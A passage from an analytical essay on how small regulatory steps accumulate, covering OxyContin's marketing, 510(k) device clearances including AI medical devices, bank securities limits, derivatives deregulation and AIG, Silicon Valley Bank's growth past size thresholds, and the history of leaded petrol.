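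The comparison with MS Contin had some basis, since the same company made both drugs, and they were closely related and subject to the same legal controls. But Purdue had at first promoted MS Contin for cancer pain, so its good record came largely from a narrower group of patients and doctors. Purdue promoted OxyContin from the start for arthritis, injuries and other chronic pain as well, and sought family doctors who would prescribe it. Far more people could get OxyContin, even though the tablet differed only slightly from MS Contin.

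OxyContin's strength also rose in steps. The FDA first approved tablets of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, then 80 and 160 milligrams for patients already used to opioids. Percocet, a common older painkiller, typically contained 5 milligrams of oxycodone. For a patient who follows the instructions, taking one 80-milligram tablet instead of two 40-milligram tablets is a small change. But someone who crushes an 80-milligram tablet gets twice as much oxycodone at once as they would from crushing a 40-milligram one. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) told GAO that the large amount of oxycodone in each tablet may have made OxyContin an attractive target for abuse.

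GAO's figures show how quickly the market grew:

| | Earlier | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales positions for OxyContin, including those of a partner company | 618 (1996) | 1,067 |
| Prescriptions for cancer pain | about 250,000 (1997) | just over 1 million |
| Prescriptions for other pain | about 670,000 (1997) | about 6.2 million |

The press began reporting widespread abuse of OxyContin in 2000. In July 2001, more than five years after the drug's approval, a boxed warning, the strongest kind the FDA uses, was added to its label. By then annual sales were passing $1 billion. By February 2002 the DEA had verified 146 deaths involving OxyContin in the previous two years.

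Feedback was slow partly because nobody was responsible for putting the evidence together. The FDA reviewed the tablet, the DEA set production quotas, and the states licensed the doctors. The FDA had 39 posts for overseeing the promotion of every prescription drug in the country, and in 2001 it received about 34,000 pieces of promotional material. Purdue had the best view of overall prescribing because it bought detailed data on what individual doctors prescribed. It had used such data for marketing from the beginning, but GAO found that it didn't start using them to look for suspicious prescribing until October 2002.

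OxyContin's share of the blame for the later opioid epidemic is disputed. GAO could not determine whether abuse was worse where the drug was more available, because the data were too poor. A Purdue spokesman, quoted in KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma Made Improper Claims Regarding Painkiller OxyContin, GAO Report Says*, said there was no clear indication that marketing had led to abuse. Opioid use would have risen anyway, because pain specialists were urging doctors to treat pain more seriously. Prescriptions of other strong opioids for non-cancer pain were also rising.

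Better evidence came later from the economist Abby Alpert and colleagues. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* (2025) reports that they concluded OxyContin's introduction and marketing played a leading part in the growth of overdose deaths. They compared other states with five that required doctors to write prescriptions for strong opioids on triplicate forms, with a copy for the state. Purdue marketed less in those five states because its own research had found that doctors disliked the forms and worried about government scrutiny. Overdose deaths then grew more slowly there than elsewhere. This is good evidence that the launch mattered, but it can't separate the effect of the drug from that of the marketing, because the five states got less of both.

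Later deaths are even harder to attribute. In 2010 Purdue replaced the original tablets with a harder-to-crush version, and some users moved to heroin. Illicit fentanyl followed. The United States had more than 67,700 opioid deaths in 2020, and roughly four in five involved synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl. Few of those people died from an OxyContin tablet, but some would probably never have used fentanyl if prescription opioids had been harder to get in the 2000s, though nobody knows precisely how many.

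In 2007 a Purdue affiliate and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding, the same offence as Massengill's, and the affiliate paid about $600 million. That year Congress also gave the FDA the power to require plans for managing a drug's risks, which had been optional. The FDA (2013) later ruled that Purdue had withdrawn the original tablets for safety reasons, and said it would not approve generic copies of them.

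### Devices cleared because they resemble earlier ones

With OxyContin, officials reasoned from resemblance inside a review that also asked for trials. For most medical devices in the United States, resemblance is the legal test. Congress first required the FDA to review devices before sale in 1976. It reserved full approval, which calls for evidence of safety and effectiveness, mainly for high-risk devices. Most others that need review take a route known as 510(k), after a section of the law, which works like this:

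1. The maker names a "predicate", a device that is already legally on the market.
2. FDA reviewers check that the new device has the same intended use.
3. They compare the technology. If it differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
4. If the reviewers are satisfied, they find the two "substantially equivalent" and clear the new device for sale.
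5. Other makers can now name the new device as their own predicate.

The fifth step creates chains in which a device cleared this year may have been compared with one from 2015, which was compared with one from 2004, and so on back to a device sold before 1976. Congress let those original devices stay on the market without testing, much as it had exempted old drugs in 1938.

A slightly worse device can pass at any link in a chain of predicates, because laboratory tests reveal little about how an implant will perform over ten years in a patient's hip. If every comparison were exact, even the last device in a long chain would be at least as safe as the original, but that would not show that the original was safe. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a study of a surgical robot, notes that the FDA has also interpreted "intended use" loosely enough to clear much-altered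 and even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. Generic drugs avoid part of this problem because regulators compare each one with a single approved product instead of with the last generic.

Hip implants are the best-known example. In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball turns in a metal socket, and wear can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh and colleagues, 2013) traced the predicates of one such hip, DePuy's ASR XL, through successive FDA clearances and found 95 different devices. Predicates are the earlier devices a maker cites to get a new one cleared. A maker can cite one for the socket and another for the ball, so there may be no single earlier device with the combination of parts that surgeons implanted. The paper points out that many predicates of this kind had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness.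 Surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results, but makers could still legally cite them.

More than 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal hips, mostly between 2003 and 2010, according to Rising and colleagues. As a group these hips failed more often than others, and one type failed in nearly half of patients within six years. A failed hip means another major operation. DePuy recalled the ASR XL worldwide in 2010. Australia had found the problem earlier through its national registry, which follows hip implants after surgery. The United States had no such registry. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that the FDA ordered manufacturers to study how their hips were performing in May 2011, when most of the patients already had them. The agency began to require full approval for these hips in 2016.

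Vaginal mesh has a similar history. Surgeons had long used synthetic mesh to repair hernias, and manufacturers adapted it to support pelvic organs that had dropped out of place. In some women the mesh eroded through the vaginal wall or caused lasting pain, and it was often very difficult to remove. In 2017, Carl Heneghan and colleagues searched FDA records and published trials for 61 of these devices. The clearances for all 61 ultimately rested on claims of equivalence to two products, one of which the manufacturer had recalled in 1999. The researchers found no clinical trial evidence for any of them at the time of clearance. When trials did appear, the median delay after clearance was five years. The FDA moved mesh for pelvic organ prolapse into its highest risk class in 2016 and ordered the remaining products off the market in 2019.

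A broader study, *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018), identified 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two had been on sale before the 1976 law, and the FDA's website had no safety data on them. Six others lacked the summaries the law requires. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results, and none contained clinical data. Manufacturers may hold unpublished evidence, but a surgeon choosing a mesh could not have seen it.

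The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, to examine the whole 510(k) process. The institute's 2011 report concluded that the process was not a reliable screen for the safety and effectiveness of moderate-risk devices and could not become one, because the law makes equivalence the test. It recommended designing a new system instead of repairing the old one, but added that devices already on the market were not necessarily unsafe. The FDA disagreed that the process should be replaced and still uses it.

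Recalls offer some evidence on whether faults pass from predicates to later devices. One estimate is that about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that was recalled. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in 2023 that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to undergo one themselves. Some of that gap may exist because certain types of device, such as ventilators and pumps, are more dangerous when they fail. Even so, a recalled predicate seems a sensible reason for reviewers to examine a device more closely.

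Defenders of the 510(k) route can point out that the great majority of cleared devices never cause serious trouble. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* review followed devices from 2008 to 2017. Within nine years, 12.6% of the 510(k) devices had been recalled, but only 0.9% had a recall in the most serious class. Among devices with full approval, the figures were 32.0% and 5.8%. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate of serious recalls in that field, at 11 of 3,194 cleared devices.

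*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and Europe*, a systematic review, cites a finding that supports a common criticism of the 510(k) route: 71% of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved 510(k) devices. But that is smaller than the route's share of submissions. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA evaluated 13,199 510(k) submissions for low- and moderate-risk devices and only 217 original applications for full approval. These numbers don't show that resemblance to an existing device is a better test than trials, because full approval covers the riskiest products, such as pacemakers. Full approval also does not always involve randomised trials, as Rita Redberg, one of Ardaugh's co-authors, told UCSF (2013).

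The stronger criticism is that a 0.9% recall rate can hide serious harm from a few devices, particularly permanent implants. The regulatory route hardly matters for wheelchairs and thermometers. But the rate measures the share of devices recalled, not the number of patients affected, and hundreds of thousands of people can receive a single family of implants before anyone knows how long the implants last. Recalls also happen only after somebody notices a problem. The 510(k) route may satisfy the conditions for safe small steps well enough for a cheap device that a doctor can remove and replace. It fails most of them for a permanent implant, because the baseline moves with each clearance, failures take years to appear, and a recall can't take the device out of the patient.

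Most medical AI now reaches American hospitals by the same route, 510(k) clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 devices up to 2023, of which 668 went through 510(k). Fewer than half of the devices' public summaries gave the study's sample size, and only six reported a randomised trial. By August 2026 the count had reached 1,357. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had tested only three of them for their effect on patients' health.

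Chains of predicates are forming among AI devices too. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 AI devices that the agency cleared by this route in 2024. They relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 91 were also AI devices and 137 had come through 510(k). Fourteen of the predicates supported more than one new device, typically within a year and a half of their own clearance, which leaves little time to learn how they perform in ordinary use. Some of the comparisons are also loose. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (2026), a survey of products for intensive care, found three devices whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

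The risks of this software are mostly different from those of a metal hip. About three-quarters of the devices counted up to 2023 were for radiology, where a doctor can usually look at the same scan. A hospital can also switch software off in an afternoon, but it can't as easily find the patients whose tumours the software missed. If a program is slightly worse than its predicate at spotting tumours, no single case will show it, and somebody would have to compare results across many hospitals.

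## What happened when financial change was treated as business as usual?

Financial regulators often build a rule around a number, such as a share of revenue or the size of a bank. If it doesn't change, the number can serve as the fixed baseline that reviewers of medical devices lacked. The US Federal Reserve raised one such limit fivefold in under ten years while the law behind it stayed the same. Regulators and Congress left another fast-growing business without limits because it consisted of private contracts between professionals. In 2018, Congress raised a size threshold just as a bank that later failed was reaching it.

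### A limit that rose from 5% to 25%

After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act (1933), which separated ordinary banking from the business of issuing and trading securities. Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from having an affiliate "engaged principally" in underwriting securities (buying newly issued shares or bonds to sell on to investors) or dealing in them. An affiliate could therefore do some of this business, and the Federal Reserve had to decide how much.

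In 1987 several banking groups applied to handle new kinds of securities through affiliates. They argued that "principally" in the law meant "chiefly", which would have let the restricted business make up almost half of an affiliate's business. The Federal Reserve's board read the word more strictly, to mean that the restricted business could not be "substantial", and decided that the limit was between 5% and 10% of the affiliate's revenue. It approved the applications by three votes to two, starting with a 5% limit to gain experience. Securities firms sued and lost. In *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the wording ambiguous and the board's reading reasonable, though it remarked that the orders did "to that extent dismantle the wall of separation".

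The limit counted only revenue from securities that banks could not handle themselves, which excluded government bonds. Most of the affiliates already underwrote and dealt in only government securities, so a company could earn all its revenue from securities without being "engaged principally" in them. Because the limit was a percentage of total revenue, an affiliate could also do more restricted business by adding unrestricted business. At 5%, an affiliate with revenue of $100 million could earn $5 million from restricted securities, and one with $400 million could earn $20 million.

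In 1989 the board raised the limit to 10% and let some affiliates handle corporate bonds and shares. In 1993 it allowed an adjustment for changes in interest rates. In 1996 it excluded interest on most investment-grade bonds from the limit, and that December it raised the limit to 25%.

The Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) justified the last increase by citing nine years of supervising the affiliates, during which the board had come to think the 10% limit was unduly strict. It added that corporate bonds and shares paid higher fees than the securities the board had first approved, so the same amount of activity now produced more revenue and reached the limit sooner. The board acknowledged that higher fees partly compensate for higher risk, but said that revenue was higher even after losses. The affiliates were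 handling corporate bonds and shares only because the board had let them in 1989, so one relaxation had become a reason for the next.

The Securities Industry Association, which represented the banks' competitors, warned that a 25% limit could make section 20 meaningless by letting banks combine with the largest investment banks. The board replied that it had examined the accounts of a sample of those investment banks, and that they did not obviously qualify under the new limit. In April 1997, a month after the limit took effect, Bankers Trust agreed to buy the investment bank Alex. Brown. A year later Citicorp agreed to merge with Travelers, an insurance group that owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. The merged group could keep all its businesses only if Congress changed the law. Congress did so in 1999 with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which repealed section 20.

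The board met the four conditions for safe small steps fairly well. It supervised the affiliates, waited seven years between the second limit and the third, and could have lowered the limit again. It also went back to its 1987 reading of the law instead of just comparing 25% with 10%. But its baseline was the word "substantial", which could be read more and more loosely. The board itself pointed out that it could not have raised the limit to 100% even if the risks were minimal, so safety alone did not settle the matter. Nine years without serious trouble were good evidence that the affiliates were safe, but much weaker evidence of what Congress had meant in 1933.

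Whether any of this contributed to the financial crisis of 2008 is disputed. Congress appointed a ten-member panel, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, to investigate the causes. Its majority blamed more than 30 years of deregulation for stripping away safeguards, and described the banks' expansion into securities in a chapter called *Deregulation Redux*. Three of the four dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, denied in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that removing the Glass-Steagall barrier was a significant cause. They noted that large firms also failed in Britain, Germany, Spain and Iceland, under different rules.

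The dissenters seem to be right about Glass-Steagall. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the best-known failures, were investment banks that had never merged with a large commercial bank, and section 20 had never stopped commercial banks from making bad mortgage loans. Citigroup, the product of the 1998 merger, supports the majority better because it needed a rescue. The original barrier may also have been based on a mistake. The Federal Reserve cited research by Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan, who found that securities underwritten by bank affiliates in the 1920s had performed better than comparable ones from independent investment banks.

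### A market of private contracts

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In an interest-rate swap, for example, a company with a variable-rate loan might pay a bank a fixed rate and receive variable payments in return, which protects it if rates rise. The company could get similar protection on a futures exchange, where a clearing house guarantees every trade. With a private, or over-the-counter, contract, it can choose the exact terms but bears the risk that the other side will not pay.

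American law generally required futures to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Swaps were so similar to futures that it was unclear whether this rule covered them, so in 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps between financially sophisticated parties if their terms were not standardised. It also studied the market that year and concluded that no fundamental change in regulation was needed at that time.

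Five years later, under its chair Brooksley Born, the CFTC asked whether that was still true. Its *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) reported that the notional amount of three common kinds of contract (the sum on which the parties calculate their payments) had grown by 154% in two and a half years, to $28.7 trillion. The contracts' market value was about 3% of that. Some contracts had become more standardised, less expert customers had entered the market, and several had suffered large losses. The CFTC asked for comments without proposing a rule, said it had "no preconceived result in mind", and promised that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

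Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan were among the officials who promptly expressed "grave concern" about the release, and the Treasury told Congress that it was "a serious development" for the market. One fear was that firms would doubt whether their existing contracts were legal. Another, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*, was that the business would move overseas.

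In *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, Greenspan (1998) made the fullest case against new rules. He told Congress that futures law dated from the 1920s and 1930s and responded to attempts to manipulate grain markets, where a speculator could try to corner the limited supply after a harvest. He argued that nobody could corner the market in dollars or interest rates, and that the parties to private derivatives were professionals who checked each other's finances, demanded collateral and could sue under ordinary contract law if a dealer deceived them. This is a strong version of the argument that existing law already covers the next step. Greenspan admitted that falling prices had not seriously tested these professionals since 1994, and had "no doubt derivatives losses will mushroom at the next significant downturn", but he saw no reason to question the market's underlying stability.

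At the same hearing, Born quoted an even franker remark Greenspan had made in May (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). He had said that the market had expanded during "unparalleled prosperity" and that nobody would know how vulnerable it was until something really tested it. Born argued that a regulator could not rely indefinitely on a study from 1993. She said that Congress's auditors had counted 360 substantial losses among derivatives users, and that the CFTC had formed no view on what to do.

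Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999. Meanwhile, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee later explained at a hearing that this turmoil and the CFTC's release had prompted a request for a study by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. The group included the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the CFTC and the securities regulator. Born had left the CFTC by the time the group reported.

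In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the President's Working Group on Financial Markets unanimously recommended excluding most swaps between sophisticated parties from the futures law. It found "no compelling evidence of problems" that would justify regulating these swaps under that law, and it said most dealers were already under direct or indirect federal oversight. The group did want regulators to oversee any clearing house for swaps, and it left open whether the market might need other rules later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* notes that Congress generally followed this approach in that act. The act also stopped states from applying their gambling laws to these contracts.

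By the end of 1998 the whole market had reached a notional $80 trillion, 72% of it in interest-rate contracts and 26% in foreign exchange. By June 2008 it was about $673 trillion. Much of the later trouble came from credit default swaps, which were a tiny part of the market when the Working Group reported. The seller of a credit default swap collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a borrower defaults. This resembles insurance, but the buyer need not own the debt, and nobody required the seller to hold reserves as an insurer must.

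American International Group (AIG), then the world's largest insurer by assets, sold these swaps through its subsidiary AIG Financial Products. Many of them covered securities backed by risky mortgages. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), the subsidiary sold $36 billion more of them in 2005, and in July 2007 it faced a demand for almost $2 billion in collateral. Many of AIG's contracts required it to hand over collateral when the securities fell in value or its own credit rating dropped, so it could run out of cash long before most of the securities defaulted. In September 2008 the government rescued AIG in return for a stake of about 80%, and eventually committed more than $180 billion.

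AIG lost about $99 billion in 2008, only partly because of the swaps. Its state-regulated life insurers had lent out securities they owned and invested the cash collateral in mortgage bonds, which also lost value.

The Commission's majority called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". They argued that credit default swaps had encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities, multiplied the bets on those securities, and added to the panic because nobody knew who owed what to whom. Born, who served on the Commission, argued in a 2011 article that decades of deregulation and failure to regulate new markets had left the financial system extremely fragile. The majority also wrote, as quoted in Insurance Journal (2011), that if states had regulated AIG's swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold adequate reserves and could not have sold protection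 to speculators. This is probably too confident about the states, because New York's insurance department had already advised in 2000, before the federal law passed, that a swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss.

In their dissent, Hennessey and his two colleagues accepted that ineffective regulation and supervision had helped cause AIG's failure, but said that derivatives unrelated to credit had not contributed meaningfully to the crisis. Peter Wallison, in a separate dissent quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2011), said the Commission "never uncovered evidence" that unregulated derivatives had contributed significantly. He blamed decades of government policy that promoted home ownership. Michel (2015), in *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess*, rejected the premise that the swaps market had been unregulated. The United States was also not unusually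 lax. Gensler (2010), who by then chaired the CFTC, knew of no major country that had directly regulated these markets in almost 30 years.

Even the majority thought missing powers were only part of the explanation, writing that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, had authority over the whole of AIG but did not recognise the danger in the company's swaps.

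Separating interest-rate and currency swaps from credit default swaps makes much of this disagreement easier to settle. The Working Group's reassuring evidence came overwhelmingly from the first two, which did not cause the crisis. Credit default swaps received the same exemption with hardly any record of their own, much as OxyContin had benefited from the good record of an older painkiller. Interest rates move a little every day, so both sides of an interest-rate swap get constant practice at handling changes in its value. But a seller of protection against mortgage defaults can collect fees for years and then owe huge sums at once, so the lack of losses for most of the boom was poor evidence of how risky these swaps were.

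There was also nobody responsible for adding up exposures across the market. A month before Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures the firm's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created. It's impossible to know whether Born's inquiry would have led to rules that restrained AIG, since the CFTC had not decided to write any rules and its authority over credit default swaps was doubtful. But a regulator that regularly collected information about the market could at least have noticed that one company was selling so much protection and buying so little.

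### A bank that outgrew its rules

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology start-ups and their investors. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter rules on capital, liquidity and stress testing. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses. Liquidity is the cash, or assets that can quickly be sold for cash, that a bank uses to pay depositors who withdraw their money. In 2015 Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his did not pose the same dangers as the largest banks.

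In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which the stricter rules automatically applied to $250 billion. It left the Federal Reserve free to apply them to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion, but in 2019 the Federal Reserve chose a much lighter set of rules for most of these. Silicon Valley Bank's parent group then grew as follows:

| End of year | Total assets | Position under the rules |
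|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $51 billion | Just above the old $50 billion threshold |
| 2018 | $57 billion | Below the new $100 billion threshold |
| 2019 | $71 billion | Below $100 billion |
| 2020 | $116 billion | Above $100 billion, but with a four-quarter average still below it |
| 2021 | $211 billion | Under the lighter rules for $100 billion to $250 billion |
| 2022 | $212 billion | Under the lighter rules, with its first supervisory stress test due in 2024 |

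Regulators average a bank's assets over four quarters so that one unusual quarter does not change its legal status. They phase in the duties that come with a larger size because a bank needs time to hire staff and build systems. Both practices are sensible for a bank that grows by 5% a year, but Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years. Its average was always well below its actual size, and it failed before it had to take its first supervisory stress test.

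Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its new deposits into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. To protect depositors above the normal insurance limit, the government had to declare that the failure threatened the whole financial system. Congress had earlier raised the size threshold for stricter oversight on the view that banks of this size generally did not pose such a threat.

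In April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. It found that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage their risks, that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and that they had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they did find. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, singled out a fourth finding, that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy" had impeded effective supervision, partly by lowering standards. KQED reported that the review blamed both the 2019 changes and this less assertive culture for letting the problems get worse.

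The review found that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). It estimated that under the liquidity rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. Its managers would have found such a shortfall hard to ignore. An earlier stress test might have helped less, because the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 assumed a deep recession with very low interest rates, and the bank was hurt by high ones.

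The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objected to blaming the 2018 reform and pointed instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. Others replied that supervisors had needed no new powers. Losing money on bonds when rates rise is one of the oldest risks in banking, and supervisors can order a bank of any size to deal with it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. This reply is strong, but thresholds also affect how closely supervisors look. A smaller team examined the bank while it had less than $100 billion in assets, and the team for larger banks took over only after most of its growth had begun.

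In this case there was a clear baseline until Congress changed it. Supervisors could see the bank's total risk, which nobody could do for AIG, but they did not act on it in time. The rules took years to catch up with the bank's growth, while depositors left in two days, too fast for anyone to respond. In 2021 the bank could have reduced its bond holdings or protected itself against rising rates at modest cost. By March 2023 neither the bank nor its supervisors could undo the damage.

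### Stopping just below the line

A size threshold gives firms a reason to stay just under it, so unusually many end up just below the line and unusually few just above it. Economists call this bunching. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson reported in 2018 that banks slightly below the Dodd-Frank thresholds of $10 billion and $50 billion had slowed their growth compared with other banks. New York Community Bank kept its assets just under $50 billion for several years and passed that figure in 2018, after Congress raised the threshold.

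Bunching below the line may do some good if large banks endanger everyone else, because it keeps some banks smaller. But a bank can also stay below the line by selling safe assets and keeping risky ones, because total assets measure size, not risk. Any rule that uses size as a stand-in for danger has the same weakness, including the compute thresholds in AI laws.

Crossing a regulatory threshold can also bring abrupt changes. In March 2023 New York Community Bank bought much of the failed Signature Bank, taking its assets over $100 billion. The following January it cut its dividend by 70%, partly to build up the capital required of larger banks, and set aside far more money for bad loans. Its shares fell by more than a third in a day. Several graduated thresholds would make such changes less abrupt, but each would give banks another threshold to stay below.

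Regulators have continued to change the size thresholds for bank rules. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, raised several of its thresholds and arranged for them to rise with inflation in future. There is a good argument for this, because a threshold fixed in dollars gradually captures smaller and smaller banks without anyone deciding that it should. A month later the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its stricter risk-management standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Inflation since 2014, when it adopted the $50 billion threshold, would justify raising it to roughly $70 billion. Raising it from there to $700 billion would need a different argument, such as evidence that the standards had done little good at banks in that range.

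## What happened when chemicals built up or were replaced by close relatives?

No one had recorded a baseline for lead in the human body, as someone had for banks and their affiliates. By the time scientists tried to find out how much lead a body would contain without pollution, it had reached everyone they could test. Some chemicals also last so long that the total amount in the environment keeps rising even if companies don't increase their yearly releases.

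### Leaded petrol and the meaning of "normal"

In 1921 General Motors found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Workers at the plants that made the additive soon began to hallucinate, and some died. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, puts the known deaths at 13 to 15 and says more than 300 men became psychotic. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference on whether the additive also endangered the public.

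Everyone there agreed that the factories had to become safer. They disagreed about exhaust fumes, which would expose many more people to much smaller amounts of lead. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor advising the industry, promised that the companies would withdraw leaded petrol if anyone showed it was an actual hazard, but said they should not discard it based on opinion. Critics had little evidence, because leaded petrol was only two years old and most of the data came from the industry or from studies the industry had sponsored.

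A committee of experts reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline. But it warned that widespread use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us", and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It wanted the investigation to continue. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the Public Health Service left that work to the industry. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

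Kehoe spent the next four decades on the question. He ran a university laboratory that the industry financed, and until 1958 he was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. In June 1966 he put his case to senators who were considering new air pollution bills, in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution's *Air Pollution Abatement* (1966):

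1. Soil, water and food all contain lead, so people have always absorbed some.
2. Adults excrete about as much as they take in. Kehoe had measured this by analysing everything that volunteers ate, drank and excreted, for up to four and a half years.
3. Poisoning begins only above a threshold. He had never seen a case in a child or adult with less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood, or roughly 80 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) in today's units.
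4. Most people are far below that threshold, so the situation was "in no sense urgent".

Kehoe based his threshold mainly on factory workers and counted as poisoning only what an experienced doctor could detect in an individual patient. Doctors examining patients one at a time would not detect a small loss of intelligence across millions of children. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether doctors agreed that lead was harmless below the level of poisoning, Kehoe said there was no consensus. He also told the senators that a recent survey of the air in Cincinnati, Los Angeles and Philadelphia would serve "as a baseline for comparison", although Americans had by then been burning leaded petrol for more than forty years.

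Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), was measuring lead to calculate the age of the earth when he found far more of it in soil, ice and his own laboratory chemicals than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep the contamination out. According to Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of his findings, he estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount. Average blood lead was about 25 µg/dL, and doctors recognised poisoning at 50 to 80. Patterson argued that such levels were only "typical", not normal, and that "natural" should mean the level before people began to pollute.

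He had good evidence of where the lead came from. Lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow from an isolated mountainside had the same mix of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different weights. Prehistoric lead from the ocean floor had a different mix. The natural level in people was harder to establish. He had no unpolluted people to test, so he inferred it from the proportions of similar metals in the body and the environment. Later work suggests that he was, if anything, too cautious. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the level before industry was 0.016 µg/dL, less than a thousandth of the 1965 average.

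Kehoe had also looked for unexposed people, first testing employees of a tetraethyl lead plant who did not handle the additive, then villagers near Mexico City. Needleman explains that both groups were in fact exposed, because the employees worked in a contaminated plant and the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes. Kehoe found lead in both groups and concluded that it was a normal part of the body. When a journal asked him to review Patterson's paper, he called its estimate of natural levels "remarkably naive" but recommended publication so that readers could see its faults. He added that human bodies appeared flexible enough to cope with the extra lead, which resembles the argument that society absorbed the last step in AI.

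In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages over five years. Makers of the additive sued, arguing that the agency had to show that lead from petrol was dangerous by itself, without counting lead from food, water and paint. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority imagined someone whose blood contained 30 µg/dL of lead from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. The judges compared the makers' approach to measuring the effect of "the fifteenth sleeping pill" in a suicide attempt, and said that regulators could hardly ever act if they had to judge each source in isolation.

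The D.C. Circuit allowed the EPA to regulate lead in petrol on the basis of suggestive but inconclusive studies, and said it might well have upheld a decision not to regulate. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of lower IQ at relatively low lead levels to 1979. Some public health specialists feared that a campaign against leaded petrol would take money and attention away from lead paint, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. Leaded petrol was also phased out because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers had begun to fit.

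As evidence accumulated, US health agencies lowered the blood-lead level that they treated as a concern in children. Ruckart, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*, list the changes:

| Year | Level (µg/dL) |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 60 |
| 1970 | 40 |
| 1975 | 30 |
| 1985 | 25 |
| 1991 | 10 |
| 2012 | 5 |
| 2021 | 3.5 |

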